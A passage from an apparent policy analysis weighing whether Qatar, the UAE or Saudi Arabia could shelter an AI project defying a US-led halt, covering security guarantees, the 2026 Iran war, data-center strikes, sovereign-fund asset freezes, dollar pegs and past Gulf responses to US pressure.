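Qatar has the strongest US promise on paper. On September 9, 2025, Israel attacked Hamas leaders in Doha, killing five Hamas members and a Qatari security officer, according to JURIST's *Trump announces formal US commitment to Qatar*. Twenty days later, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (2025). It commits the United States to treat any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to US peace and security. The United States must respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary. CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls this explicit guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country.

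The order still lets the president decide which measures are appropriate, and under its last section nobody can enforce it against the United States. Axios' *U.S. security guarantee for Qatar sparks jealousy and confusion* (2025) points out that the Senate never ratified the order, so this president or the next could drop it.

The UAE has a vaguer promise. In September 2024 President Biden named it a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India shared. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024) affirms an American commitment to the UAE's "security and territorial defense" and to helping it obtain the weapons it needs, but does not specify what the United States would do if someone attacked the UAE. A later president could ignore the statement, though so far the policy has continued under Biden's successor. The UAE Embassy's *UAE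 and US Defense Systems Cooperation* reports that the two governments signed a letter of intent in 2025 to expand the partnership.

The UAE also has a Defense Cooperation Agreement with the United States, which took effect in May 2019 and runs for 15 years, so it could outlast the next president's first term. It covers joint training, arms transfers and the storage of American equipment. *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, states that the agreement is not a mutual defense treaty, so it does not oblige the United States to fight for the UAE.

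Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement with the United States in November 2025. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) says the agreement eases access for American defense firms and provides Saudi money to offset US costs, but it mentions no promise to defend the kingdom. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the agreement gives US forces wider access. The Nation (2025) reports that the governments did not disclose the full details, and that Senator Jeanne Shaheen objected to any security commitment made without the Senate's consent. The United States may have privately made a stronger promise, but without Senate approval it would probably bind a later president no more than the Qatar order does.

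Trump also made Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally, a status Qatar has held since 2022. The one-paragraph designation appears in the Federal Register as *Designation of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia as a Major Non-NATO Ally* (2026). The status brings military and economic privileges but no security commitment, according to Daily Sabah's *US designates Saudi major non-NATO ally as MBS visits Washington*. A president can end it after giving Congress 30 days' notice, under the law reproduced in FindLaw's *22 U.S.C. § 2321k*.

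| State | Main public promise | Form | How a president could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | To respond to an armed attack with "appropriate measures" | Executive order, 2025 | Sign another order |
| UAE | Commitment to its "security and territorial defense" | Joint statement, 2024 | Stop honoring it |
| Saudi Arabia | No public promise to defend it | Defense agreement, 2025; major non-NATO ally status, 2026 | Exit terms of the agreement undisclosed; 30 days' notice ends the status |

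A treaty would be harder to abandon, but a president could still end one, as President Carter did with the US defense treaty with Taiwan, on a year's notice. A Gulf ruler has a weaker US commitment than Taiwan had, and nothing in the public texts would stop a president from making protection conditional on expelling a project.

### Bases and air defense

American forces operate from all three countries. Qatar hosts thousands of US troops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Qatar* (2025), many of them at Al Udeid. US and French forces share Al Dhafra in the UAE, and American aircraft use Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. These bases probably deter some attacks in peacetime, but in 2026 the rulers needed American air defenses more than deterrence.

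The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Iran immediately struck all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc of Arab monarchies that includes the three states. By May 17 it had fired more than 6,700 drones and missiles at them, nearly half at the UAE, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Arab Gulf States, the Iran Conflict, and U.S. Relations* (2026). Air defenses stopped the vast majority. Most of the systems the report names are American, including Patriot and THAAD, which can shoot down ballistic missiles. US officers also credit the links between American and Gulf defense networks for the interceptions.

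A small drop in the share of drones and missiles that such a defense stops can lead to much more damage. If a country stops 95% of 3,000 drones and missiles, 150 get through. If it runs short of interceptors and stops only 85%, 450 get through. The percentages are invented, but the UAE faced roughly 3,000 drones and missiles in eleven weeks.

Gulf armies can fire their Patriots without American permission, but they cannot make new interceptors. In March and May the Trump administration used emergency powers to speed up more than $30 billion in sales of munitions and air defenses to Qatar, the UAE and three other partners, skipping the usual congressional review. The UAE's share since the war began is about $8.6 billion, more than half of it for a long-range radar that works with THAAD.

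### Whether the protection works

The rulers have good reasons to doubt US protection. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities and briefly cut the kingdom's output by about half. Washington blamed Iran and sent extra troops and air defenses, but it did not strike back. The attack on Doha was a different kind of failure, because the attacker was an American partner. The US forces at Al Udeid, in the same small country, did not prevent it.

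The Qatar order also did not stop Iran from attacking Qatar. In March 2026 Iran hit the Ras Laffan gas complex and destroyed about 17% of the country's liquefied natural gas export capacity, a loss that QatarEnergy expects to last for years. The attack is a poor test of whether the order can deter Iran, because the United States was already bombing Iran and had few further threats to make. But it does show that an American guarantee can fail when American policy has started the war.

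Gulf governments reportedly urged Trump in January not to attack Iran, and some refused to let US aircraft cross their airspace for an attack. Iran struck them anyway. In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that did not address the GCC's main security concerns, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran war transforms Arab Gulf region* (2026). *Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026) reported that Gulf confidence in US protection was "deeply shaken".

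Despite the memorandum, Emirati officials were calling the situation "neither war nor peace" by late August. In September, Gulf leaders met Trump in New York while he considered whether to "annihilate" Iran's regime. According to *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026), the leaders feared being drawn deeper into the war as American protection weakened.

Some of this distrust predates the war. In *Are Qatar and Saudi Arabia Reassessing Their Reliance on the US?*, Sheline (2026) drew on interviews with officials and experts in both countries and found them reconsidering the guarantee when Washington was still only threatening to attack Iran. In *In America First era, Persian Gulf states beef up security*, Freer (2026) argues that the move away from reliance on US bases began before the war.

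Although the rulers distrust the United States, they have no other protector as strong. In September the Congressional Research Service judged that no other single power could give the UAE as much military help as the United States. Krasna (2026), in *The United Arab Emirates*, describes Abu Dhabi as committing more firmly to its existing alliances after Iran's attacks. Salem (2026), in *The US will remain central to Gulf and Arab security*, expects the American role to last, though on different terms.

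A Gulf ruler can resent the US for starting a war against his advice and still need its interceptors immediately. For the next few years that need will probably outweigh his resentment, so a US threat to withhold help would still frighten him. Over a decade the balance could shift, because resentment gives him a reason to pay for alternatives to US protection.

### The strikes on data centers

On March 1, the second day of the war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports structural damage and power failures. Two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's UAE region went offline. Each zone is a separate group of data centers meant to keep working when another zone fails. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. The Uptime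 Institute, which studies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

The authorities cut power to one cluster of Amazon's buildings because of a fire, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages disrupted banking and payments. Amazon warned within days that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In September its website still showed disruption in the region, according to 财联社's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report on the UAE's AI campus.

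Later in March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard declared that Middle Eastern facilities connected to 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Cisco, were legitimate targets. Reuters' sources expect the redesigned Emirati campus to have its own missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming and some underground buildings. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as military data centers, inside mountains.

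The Congressional Research Service identifies a damaged Amazon facility in Abu Dhabi as Stargate UAE. This is probably a mistake, because Reuters treats the Amazon sites and the campus separately and reports that the campus's first phase is going ahead. The same passage says OpenAI had not signed a lease at the site by September, perhaps because of the war. If that is right, OpenAI's place there is less certain than Epoch AI's listing suggests.

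A strike on a training run would be more likely to destroy the machines than the model. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so a project that kept a copy elsewhere might lose only a few hours' work. Amazon could order new servers for its damaged buildings, but a host that had defied Washington would struggle to replace its chips and might also be short of interceptors for the next attack.

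### What Washington could withdraw

Closing the bases would be the most dramatic punishment but the least credible threat. The United States has used them for major operations since the 1980s and needs them against Iran now. It also could not easily remove air defenses from Al Udeid or Al Dhafra while its own troops were there. A Gulf ruler would reasonably doubt that any president would give Iran such a victory because of one AI project.

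This could change if Washington wanted to leave anyway. As of June, US defense officials had not said whether they would maintain, expand or reduce their presence, and the Pentagon's chief financial officer declined to estimate the cost of repairing the bases. In *Iran Has Tested the Gulf. Now Washington Must Rethink Its Security Role*, Raufoglu interviews Allison Minor, a former Trump White House official who wants a shift toward a regional defense system built on shared capabilities. A president who already planned to withdraw would lose little by carrying out the threat. But the threat would also sway the ruler less, because he might expel the project and lose the bases anyway.

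Withholding interceptors is a much more credible threat. Analysts have warned that some types are scarce, so any that Washington kept from one partner could go to another. A president might not have to announce a punishment, because the emergency powers that sped up this year's sales are optional. Without them, a sale goes through the normal review, where opponents in Congress can try to block it. Several members already want to stop arms sales to the UAE over its reported role in Sudan, and they would gain allies if it sheltered the project.

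Washington could also cancel undelivered weapons. In September the administration proposed to sell Saudi Arabia 48 F-35 fighters, which Riyadh would not want to lose. The Biden administration paused a sale of the same aircraft to the UAE in 2021, partly because of Emirati ties with China, and the two governments have still not reached a final agreement. Sharing less radar and warning data would probably hurt the Gulf states sooner, but it could also endanger American troops nearby.

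A smaller punishment can deter a ruler more than a larger one if he thinks it is more likely, because his expected loss from retaliation (*rL* in the rule for when shelter is worthwhile) can be higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he would lose 1,000 if the United States left completely but thinks this only 3% likely. His expected loss is 30. If he would lose 100 from slower deliveries of interceptors and thinks them 60% likely, his expected loss is 60, twice as much.

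The host could also retaliate by closing its airspace or ending its help against Iran. The UAE's help has become especially important. The Emiratis reportedly bombed Iranian energy sites. In August they suspended all trade and financial transactions with Iran, reportedly at Washington's request, although they had supplied about a third of Iran's imports in 2024. They also sanctioned the local branches of an Iranian bank. The July chip rule rewarded part of this help, and a president who punished Abu Dhabi over an AI project could lose the rest of it.

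That help is already uncertain. In September the crown prince of Abu Dhabi met Iran's president at a summit in New Delhi, and Anwar Gargash, an Emirati presidential adviser, said that geography left "no alternative to engagement". American officials might therefore hesitate to push the UAE further toward Iran. If missiles were already falling, however, the UAE would need help first, because it cannot move and the United States has other bases and aircraft carriers.

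Much also depends on why the president ordered the halt, which a Gulf ruler would have to judge. A president who wanted to satisfy voters would probably not risk losing a base over a breach, but one who believed the project could kill millions of people might accept losing several.

### Whether the project would become a target

Iran would have different reasons for attacking a sheltered project than it had for attacking Amazon. The Revolutionary Guard chose companies because of their American connections, and a project that Washington had outlawed would be a poor symbol of American power. But Tehran would still have a motive, because a leading AI model under Emirati control would strengthen a country that has reportedly bombed Iran.

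The attack on Doha is a more worrying precedent. Qatar had let Hamas open its office there at American request, and Israel still tried to kill the group's leaders in the city. A fleeing project would arrive against American wishes, so a government that considered it dangerous might expect little American objection to an attack. The Qatar order would require the US to respond to an attack on "critical infrastructure", but the president who ordered the halt would choose the response, and a diplomatic protest might be enough to comply.

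An American air strike on a partner's territory seems very unlikely while US troops are based there. Sabotage or a cyberattack would be easier to deny and less likely to kill anyone. Some proposals for an international halt would let member countries act against countries that don't join, which would make force more plausible.

The danger varies with the grade of shelter. A large training site is easy to find and slow to rebuild. Someone could move a file of model weights before a missile arrived, so an attacker would gain little by bombing the building that held it. An office of thirty researchers could still be a target, because a fleeing project's value may lie in what a few people know, and Israel's strike in Doha was aimed at individuals. Researchers who feared such an attack might refuse an offer that their leaders wanted to accept.

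### Other protectors

Saudi Arabia has done the most to find allies elsewhere. Eight days after the attack on Doha, it signed a mutual defense agreement with nuclear-armed Pakistan. The two governments declared that they would treat aggression against either as aggression against both. On August 7, 2026, the kingdom signed a wider pact with Pakistan and Turkey, the Mecca Joint Defense Agreement. Fighting soon resumed between Saudi Arabia and the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen. Arab Center Washington DC's *How Smaller GCC States Are Navigating the Mecca Defense Agreement* (2026) says this raises the question of whether Pakistan and Turkey might have to help.

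These pacts give Riyadh little protection against the punishments Washington is most likely to use. An ally's promise to fight an invader doesn't help if Washington delays a shipment of interceptors. Pakistan and Turkey also have their own interests in Washington and would gain little from a quarrel over someone else's AI project. The pacts might still embolden a Saudi ruler by making an Iranian attack seem less likely. In October the Saudi defense minister, Pakistan's army chief and Turkey's intelligence chief met Iran's president together in Tehran, so the group is also a way to negotiate with Iran.

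Israel would be an awkward substitute for US protection of the UAE. It supplied the UAE with at least one Iron Dome air defense battery and Israeli soldiers to operate it, and RUSI's *Iran War Grew UAE–Israel Security Ties* calls the UAE Israel's most operationally significant Arab partner. But Israel also depends on Washington and would be unlikely to help a country that had broken an American halt.

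Defenses against cheap drones are the easiest part of US protection to replace. All three states signed defense agreements with Ukraine in March, and Ukrainian experts now advise the UAE. Ballistic missiles are a harder problem. The Emirati company Edge is working with South Korea's Hanwha on a system to stop them, but a new network will take years to build.

Some analysts want the Gulf states to pool their defenses. Hellyer (2026), in *How the Iran War Forced the Gulf to Rethink Its Security*, argues that they have little choice. Chatham House's *A new security strategy for the Gulf Arab states* (2026) also proposes a non-aggression pact with Iran and a more advisory role for the United States. Qatar and Saudi Arabia took a step in this direction by signing a defense cooperation agreement, The National reported on December 2 (*Qatar and Saudi Arabia sign defence co-operation agreement*,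 2026). Tension between Riyadh and Abu Dhabi is an obstacle to a wider agreement. A real peace with Iran would reduce the value of American protection more than any of these pacts would.

### How the three states differ

The UAE would probably suffer first if interceptors stopped arriving, because Iran has attacked it more than any other GCC member. It also has the most to offer Washington in return for patience, at least while the campaign against Iran continues. Washington might therefore tolerate the UAE hosting a few researchers with visas, but probably not a training run next to an American air base.

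Qatar has the clearest American promise of protection and hosts the largest American base in the region, so Washington would find it hard to abandon. But it is small and lies across the Gulf from Iran, and a single attack on one complex knocked out a sixth of its gas export capacity. A president could also revoke the guarantee quickly, without moving any troops, and Iran would notice. Of the three rulers, the emir probably has the strongest military reason to refuse anything beyond the lightest grade of shelter.

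Saudi Arabia is the hardest to deter by military means. It has the most territory and the most allies besides the United States, and the war has already strained its relations with Washington, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress for review* (2026). It also has less formal protection to lose, because the United States has not publicly promised to defend it. The renewed conflict with the Houthis makes the kingdom easier to deter for now, since it needs air defenses and the United States is the main supplier. A project would have a better chance in Riyadh once that fighting had stopped and the F-35s had arrived, although the Saudi air force would still need American parts to keep them flying.

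## Oil wealth and access to Western markets

Of the things a fleeing project needs, only money is abundant in all three states. Their sovereign wealth funds could pay for a very large data center many times over. But the funds keep much of that wealth in American markets, where the US president can freeze it, and all three states peg their currencies to the dollar.

### Where the money is

*Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (Roll, 2026) estimates that the three states' five main funds hold about $3.5 trillion, nearly a quarter of all sovereign wealth fund assets. The largest is the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), with an estimated $1.18 trillion (GulfBase, 2026). The Mubadala figures come from Asia Asset Management's *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala’s assets grow 17% in 2025* (2026), and the PIF figures from The National's *Saudi wealth fund PIF’s profit doubles on higher revenue*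 (2026). Phenomenal World cites the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) figure, which dates from September 2025.

| Fund | State | Assets | Where it invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADIA | UAE | $1.18 trillion | 45–60% in North America |
| PIF | Saudi Arabia | Over $900 billion | 76% at home, 20% abroad, 4% treasury |
| QIA | Qatar | $524 billion | Large stakes in US and European companies |
| Mubadala | UAE | $385 billion | 44% in North America, 24% in the UAE |
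| ADQ, now part of L'imad | UAE | $251 billion | Mainly the UAE's own region |

ADIA's range for North America, which The National (2026) took from the fund's annual review, implies that it holds $530 billion to $710 billion there. Mubadala holds about $170 billion more. Some of this is in Canada, but most is presumably in the United States, so a US order could probably reach well over half a trillion dollars of Abu Dhabi's assets.

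Saudi Arabia has much less at risk. PIF has about a fifth of its assets, or $180 billion, invested across all foreign countries. Its reported holdings of US shares have fallen to $12.9 billion, according to Arab News' *Saudi Public Investment Fund cuts US equity holdings to $12.9bn*, partly because it moved its stake in the game publisher Take-Two to a subsidiary. That figure omits companies PIF owns privately, such as Electronic Arts, which a PIF-led group bought for $55 billion in August.

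The Gulf states' exposure to the United States was partly deliberate. Roll writes that until the 1990s they invested their surpluses mainly in US government bonds, which helped strengthen the alliance with their most important protector. They have since moved into riskier assets, but Abu Dhabi, at least, still invests more in the United States than anywhere else.

### Pledges and stakes in AI companies

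In 2025 the three rulers promised President Trump more than $3 trillion of investment in the United States, which is close to the total assets of the five funds. Zalayat writes that the rulers hope the promises will persuade future administrations to keep supplying chips and military protection. The UAE's share is $1.4 trillion over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, more than the roughly $110 billion that all five funds together invested worldwide in 2024, so the pledges are better understood as a sign of goodwill than as a spending plan.

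A ruler could threaten to withdraw his investment pledge if Washington pressed him over a fleeing project, though the United States might never have received the money anyway. But Trump seems to value these pledges. MEED reports that when the UAE sought financial help in April 2026, he recalled getting it to invest $1 trillion and said "if I could help them, I would".

The stakes in AI companies are smaller but already paid for. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, closed its first fund at $49 billion in July. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists OpenAI and SpaceX among its 14 investments and reports that it joined Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May. MGX had already helped lead an Anthropic round in February, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion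 AI Bet* (2026). Kruppa and Gardizy's *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers* reports that MGX was due to become the largest shareholder in Aligned Data Centers, a major US operator that sold for $40 billion.

Qatar and Saudi Arabia have invested in some of the same companies. Phenomenal World describes QIA as a significant investor in Anthropic's $13 billion round of September 2025, and QIA and MGX both joined a $20 billion round for xAI. Humain put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX bought it.

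These minority stakes don't give a Gulf ruler the power to move a company or its model weights abroad, but they do give him a reason to avoid a quarrel with it. If a team broke away from Anthropic and took its weights to Abu Dhabi, MGX's chairman would be helping to steal from a company in which MGX had invested. A broad halt would weaken that reason, because AI shares would probably lose much of their value whatever the ruler did. ADIA's holdings would lose less because it invests across many industries.

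### What the war did to the three budgets

The war with Iran almost closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and a quarter of its liquefied natural gas, according to the IMF. A country's losses depended largely on whether it had another way to export. Saudi Arabia can pipe oil to the Red Sea and the UAE can pipe some to a port outside the strait, but Qatar ships its gas through Hormuz.

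Qatar's oil and gas revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 75% lower than a year earlier, according to the Turkish report *Katar bütçesi Hürmüz kriziyle ilk 9 ayda 54,3 milyar riyal açık verdi* (Haberler, 2026). The government took in 17.1 billion riyals that quarter and spent 39.9 billion, according to *State budget posts QR22.8 billion deficit in Q3 2026* (The Peninsula, 2026). The deficit is about $6.3 billion, or $25 billion a year at the same rate. The Qatar Investment Authority's assets could cover that for about 20 years, so Qatar is a long way from running out of money.

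MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) puts Saudi Arabia's expected revenue for 2026 at 3.7% above budget. Oil output fell from 9.3 million to 7.9 million barrels a day over the first nine months of the year, but the price averaged $88.7 a barrel. Spending rose much faster than revenue because of food stockpiles, support for public service companies and accelerated military plans. The government now expects a deficit of 245 billion riyals ($65 billion), or 4.9% of GDP, instead of the 165 billion it had budgeted. For 2027 it plans a deficit of 191 billion riyals ($51 billion).

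The UAE's economy has also suffered. The Institute of International Finance, a banking industry group, expects it to shrink by 1.4% in 2026, compared with 0.5% for Saudi Arabia and 9.4% for Qatar, Zawya reports. But the UAE began in a strong position. Before the war, the IMF expected it to run surpluses worth $158 billion over five years, according to Alexander. Alexander adds that a lasting rise in oil prices could leave some Gulf states better off.

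### What a refuge would cost

Alexander estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs "$10–$20 billion or more", but $10 billion looks far too low if the price includes chips. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE should cost about $30 billion. Alexander also cites a McKinsey projection that the world would spend $5.2 trillion to expand AI data centers from 44 to 156 GW, or $46 billion per added gigawatt. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, about $35 billion of it for Nvidia's products. Huang has an interest in high spending, but his figure is roughly in line with McKinsey's.

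A host that built a 1 GW refuge for $50 billion and ran it for three years would spend about $54 billion in total, nearly all of it on construction and chips. At full power, the refuge would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $260 million at 3 cents each. A staff of 500 at $2 million each would cost another $1 billion a year. The power price and staff costs are assumptions, but doubling both would add only about $4 billion to the total.

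| State | Cost as a share of its funds in the first table | Fund assets per resident |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 3% | $165,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | $26,000 |
| Qatar | 10% | $175,000 |

The last column uses rough populations of 11 million for the UAE, 35 million for Saudi Arabia and 3 million for Qatar. Citizens are a small minority in the UAE and Qatar, so the gap with Saudi Arabia is even wider per citizen. Most of the Emirati money belongs to Abu Dhabi, not to the country as a whole.

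Spread over three years, the cost is $18 billion a year. That would take a little over half of the surplus the IMF expected for the UAE before the war. If Saudi Arabia borrowed the money, its planned 2027 deficit would rise from 3.6% of GDP to about 4.9%, the same as in 2026. If Qatar's income stayed as low as in the third quarter, it would spend $43 billion a year more than it earned. Over three years, that would use up a quarter of QIA's assets, before any investment returns.

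All three could afford the refuge, though only the UAE could do so easily. A smaller one would be a negligible expense for any of them. Thirty researchers at $2 million each would cost $60 million a year, about what the Qatari government spent every 12 hours in the third quarter.

However, $50 billion is the price for a buyer with American permission, so a host's money would be much more useful before a halt than after one. Abu Dhabi would also be putting far more than the construction cost at risk, since its two biggest funds have at least 13 times that amount invested in North America.

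### How a freeze would work

To use IEEPA against a host, a president would declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. A forbidden AI project in a foreign capital would probably qualify, since courts rarely question such declarations. The president would then sign an order blocking the property of anyone who supported the project, and the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control would add supporters to its sanctions list.

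From then on, American banks, brokers and companies would have to freeze any property of the listed parties that they held. The owner keeps title to frozen shares but cannot sell them, move them or collect the dividends. Under a Treasury rule, the freeze also covers any company in which listed parties together own at least half. IEEPA lets a president confiscate the property only if its owner took part in an attack or armed hostilities against the United States. The funds would therefore get their money back if the dispute ended. This makes a freeze less harmful to the ruler, but it also lets Washington offer to release the money in exchange for closing the project.

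The president could choose how severe the sanctions would be. Sanctioning only the project would stop Americans from dealing with it and do almost no harm to the United States. Sanctioning the company that housed it, such as G42 or Humain, would do more damage because these companies rely on American suppliers. The president could also sanction Sheikh Tahnoon personally, but that would not automatically freeze MGX, which he chairs, because the Treasury rule depends on ownership. Freezing the assets of ADIA or a central bank would be the most severe option.

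The United States has frozen other states' wealth before, though not a close partner's. President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets in 1979, and President Obama froze more than $30 billion of Libyan assets in 2011, including those of Libya's sovereign wealth fund. ADIA, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, probably has more than 15 times the Libyan amount invested in North America.

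A ruler who expected a freeze could try to move his money first. He could sell shares in listed companies within weeks, but private holdings take months or years to sell. Mubadala has 42% of its assets in private equity and another 17% in real estate and infrastructure. American banks would also notice if ADIA began selling hundreds of billions of dollars in assets, and officials might ask why.

### Banks and the dollar pegs

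Secondary sanctions would let Washington put pressure on Gulf banks even if they held no assets worth freezing. When a bank in Riyadh sends dollars abroad, the payment usually passes through a correspondent account, which the bank keeps at an American bank. The Treasury could threaten to close that account if the Saudi bank served the sanctioned project. Without the account, the bank would find it very hard to pay for imports or settle oil sales in dollars, so it would almost certainly drop the project to keep the account.

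The threat of losing US correspondent accounts can be enough to bring down a bank. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed to bar ABLV, a Latvian bank, from these accounts because of money laundering. Depositors withdrew their money, and less than two weeks after the proposal, before any ban took effect, European regulators declared that the bank was failing. A Gulf government could rescue its own bank, or create a small one with no foreign business to pay the project's bills. The small bank could pay for local salaries and electricity, but it could not easily pay for equipment from abroad.

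The currency pegs create a different risk. The UAE fixes the dirham at 3.67 to the dollar, Saudi Arabia the riyal at 3.75 and Qatar its riyal at 3.64. To keep such a rate, a central bank must sell dollars from its reserves to anyone who wants to exchange local money for them. If residents feared that the United States was about to freeze their country's assets, many would buy dollars at once, reducing its reserves. A freeze on the reserves could break the peg within days.

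Even a very rich state can worry about its access to dollars. In April 2026, the UAE's central bank governor, Khaled Mohamed Balama, raised the idea of a currency swap with US officials, in which the United States would temporarily supply dollars in exchange for dirhams. Ma (2026), in *UAE officials reportedly warned they may be forced to use yuan*, puts the UAE's reserves at $270 billion. MEED describes the request as a precaution to protect the dirham's peg to the dollar, since the war had damaged oil and gas facilities and disrupted the tanker traffic that brings in most of the country's dollars. CTech argues that the problem was the country's reliance on trust, readily available cash and open capital markets, rather than a lack of money.

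The Emiratis also reportedly hinted that they might have to sell oil in yuan if dollars ran short. The hint makes sense as a bargaining move, but selling oil in yuan would be a poor way to escape American sanctions. The funds' existing assets would still be in the United States, and China restricts moving money in and out. A state that had pegged its currency to the dollar for decades would also need years to switch.

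### Why Washington might hold back

A broad freeze would also hurt Americans by making other governments wonder whether their own money was safe in the United States, though share prices would not necessarily crash, because a frozen fund could not sell its shares. Saudi Arabia and Qatar might move their funds elsewhere if Washington froze ADIA, even if neither was involved in the project. Roll notes that Europe already attracts Gulf funds because of its size and stability, especially while the United States is unpredictable under Trump.

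American companies would lose a major source of capital in a freeze. Mubadala put $12.9 billion into AI and digital technology in 2025, and QIA put in $4 billion, according to The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026). MGX's fund also contains money from North American, European and Asian investors, who would object. PIF has bought $65 billion worth from American suppliers since 2017, and in July it signed an agreement with the US Export-Import Bank to finance up to $15 billion of such purchases.

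The Treasury can license exceptions, but sanctions on a large company can still do more damage than intended. In April 2018 it sanctioned Rusal, a Russian aluminum producer, and the price of aluminum rose by about 30% in two weeks. The Treasury soon gave customers more time to wind down their business with Rusal, and it lifted the sanctions in January 2019, after the company's main owner gave up control. A fund the size of ADIA has many more connections to American business than Rusal did, so a president would probably sanction the project and its landlord first.

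Members of the Trump administration also have personal reasons for restraint. Phenomenal World reports that shortly before Trump's inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company led by the Trump and Witkoff families. MGX later invested $2 billion in the exchange Binance using World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren saying that Trump made $263 million from the Emirati deal. The report finds no evidence in the July chip rule that these dealings influenced it.

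If Trump froze Sheikh Tahnoon's assets, he would be sanctioning a large shareholder in his own family's business. That makes a freeze less likely, but the sheikh should not rely on it. The business ties would mean little to the next president, and Congress would probably investigate any special treatment of a state that had broken a halt. A milder response, such as a long delay in sanctioning anyone, seems more plausible than open permission.

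The effect of an American freeze depends heavily on whether Europe joins it. QIA is a leading shareholder in Volkswagen, Deutsche Bank and the shipping company Hapag-Lloyd, and owns expensive property in London and Paris. A freeze by the United States alone would not directly block these holdings, though European banks would be wary of handling them. If European governments had also signed the halt, Qatar could lose access to its American and European assets at once, and Abu Dhabi would have far fewer places to move its money.

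### Borrowers and savers

Of the three states, Saudi Arabia has the fewest assets to freeze and the greatest need to borrow. MEED's *Saudi pre-budget leans on borrowing to fund projects* (2026) describes a plan to fund the kingdom's priority projects with debt, project finance and private capital. Financing costs are due to rise by 31% in 2027. Even without formal sanctions, a dispute with Washington could become expensive if lenders waited to see how it ended before buying more Saudi bonds.

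This pressure would take time to work. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, says the kingdom does not need to draw on its reserves, which have grown by about 20% since 2022, and that its debt is low compared with other large economies, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia has no need to tap reserves* (2026). He has reason to reassure lenders, but other evidence supports him. By May the kingdom had completed its borrowing plan for 2026, and Moody's had reaffirmed its high credit rating, Deloitte (2026) reports. About 90% of its debt has a fixed interest rate, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026), so higher rates would mainly affect new loans. An extra percentage point of interest on a year's deficit of $51 billion would cost only about $500 million a year. Losing access to lenders would be far worse, and would force the crown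 prince to choose between the AI project and his other plans.

The UAE could do without lenders for years, but it has the most to lose from an asset freeze. It is also a financial center, and foreign banks and companies in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could leave at the first sign of sanctions. Qatar has about as much wealth per person and could also manage without lenders, but it now needs its savings to replace lost gas income, so a freeze would hurt it more in 2027 than it would have before the war.

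## How they have answered earlier US demands

A ruler weighing an American threat would look first at how earlier disputes with Washington ended. No public record shows a US administration asking a Gulf state to close an AI project, but American officials have asked these states to drop Chinese partners, stop a building project, turn away Russian money, delay an oil decision and expel a militant group. Gulf governments refused two of these requests. More often, they agreed and then kept part of what they had agreed to give up.

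### G42 and Huawei

In 2022 US intelligence agencies learned that G42 had provided Huawei with technology that helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Middle East Eye. The next year BIS held private talks with G42. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) cites people familiar with the talks as saying that G42 agreed to reduce its presence in China or face possible penalties.

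G42 wanted to build large AI systems, and only American companies sold the chips it needed in any quantity. In December 2023 it announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The public break came one to two years after the intelligence finding.

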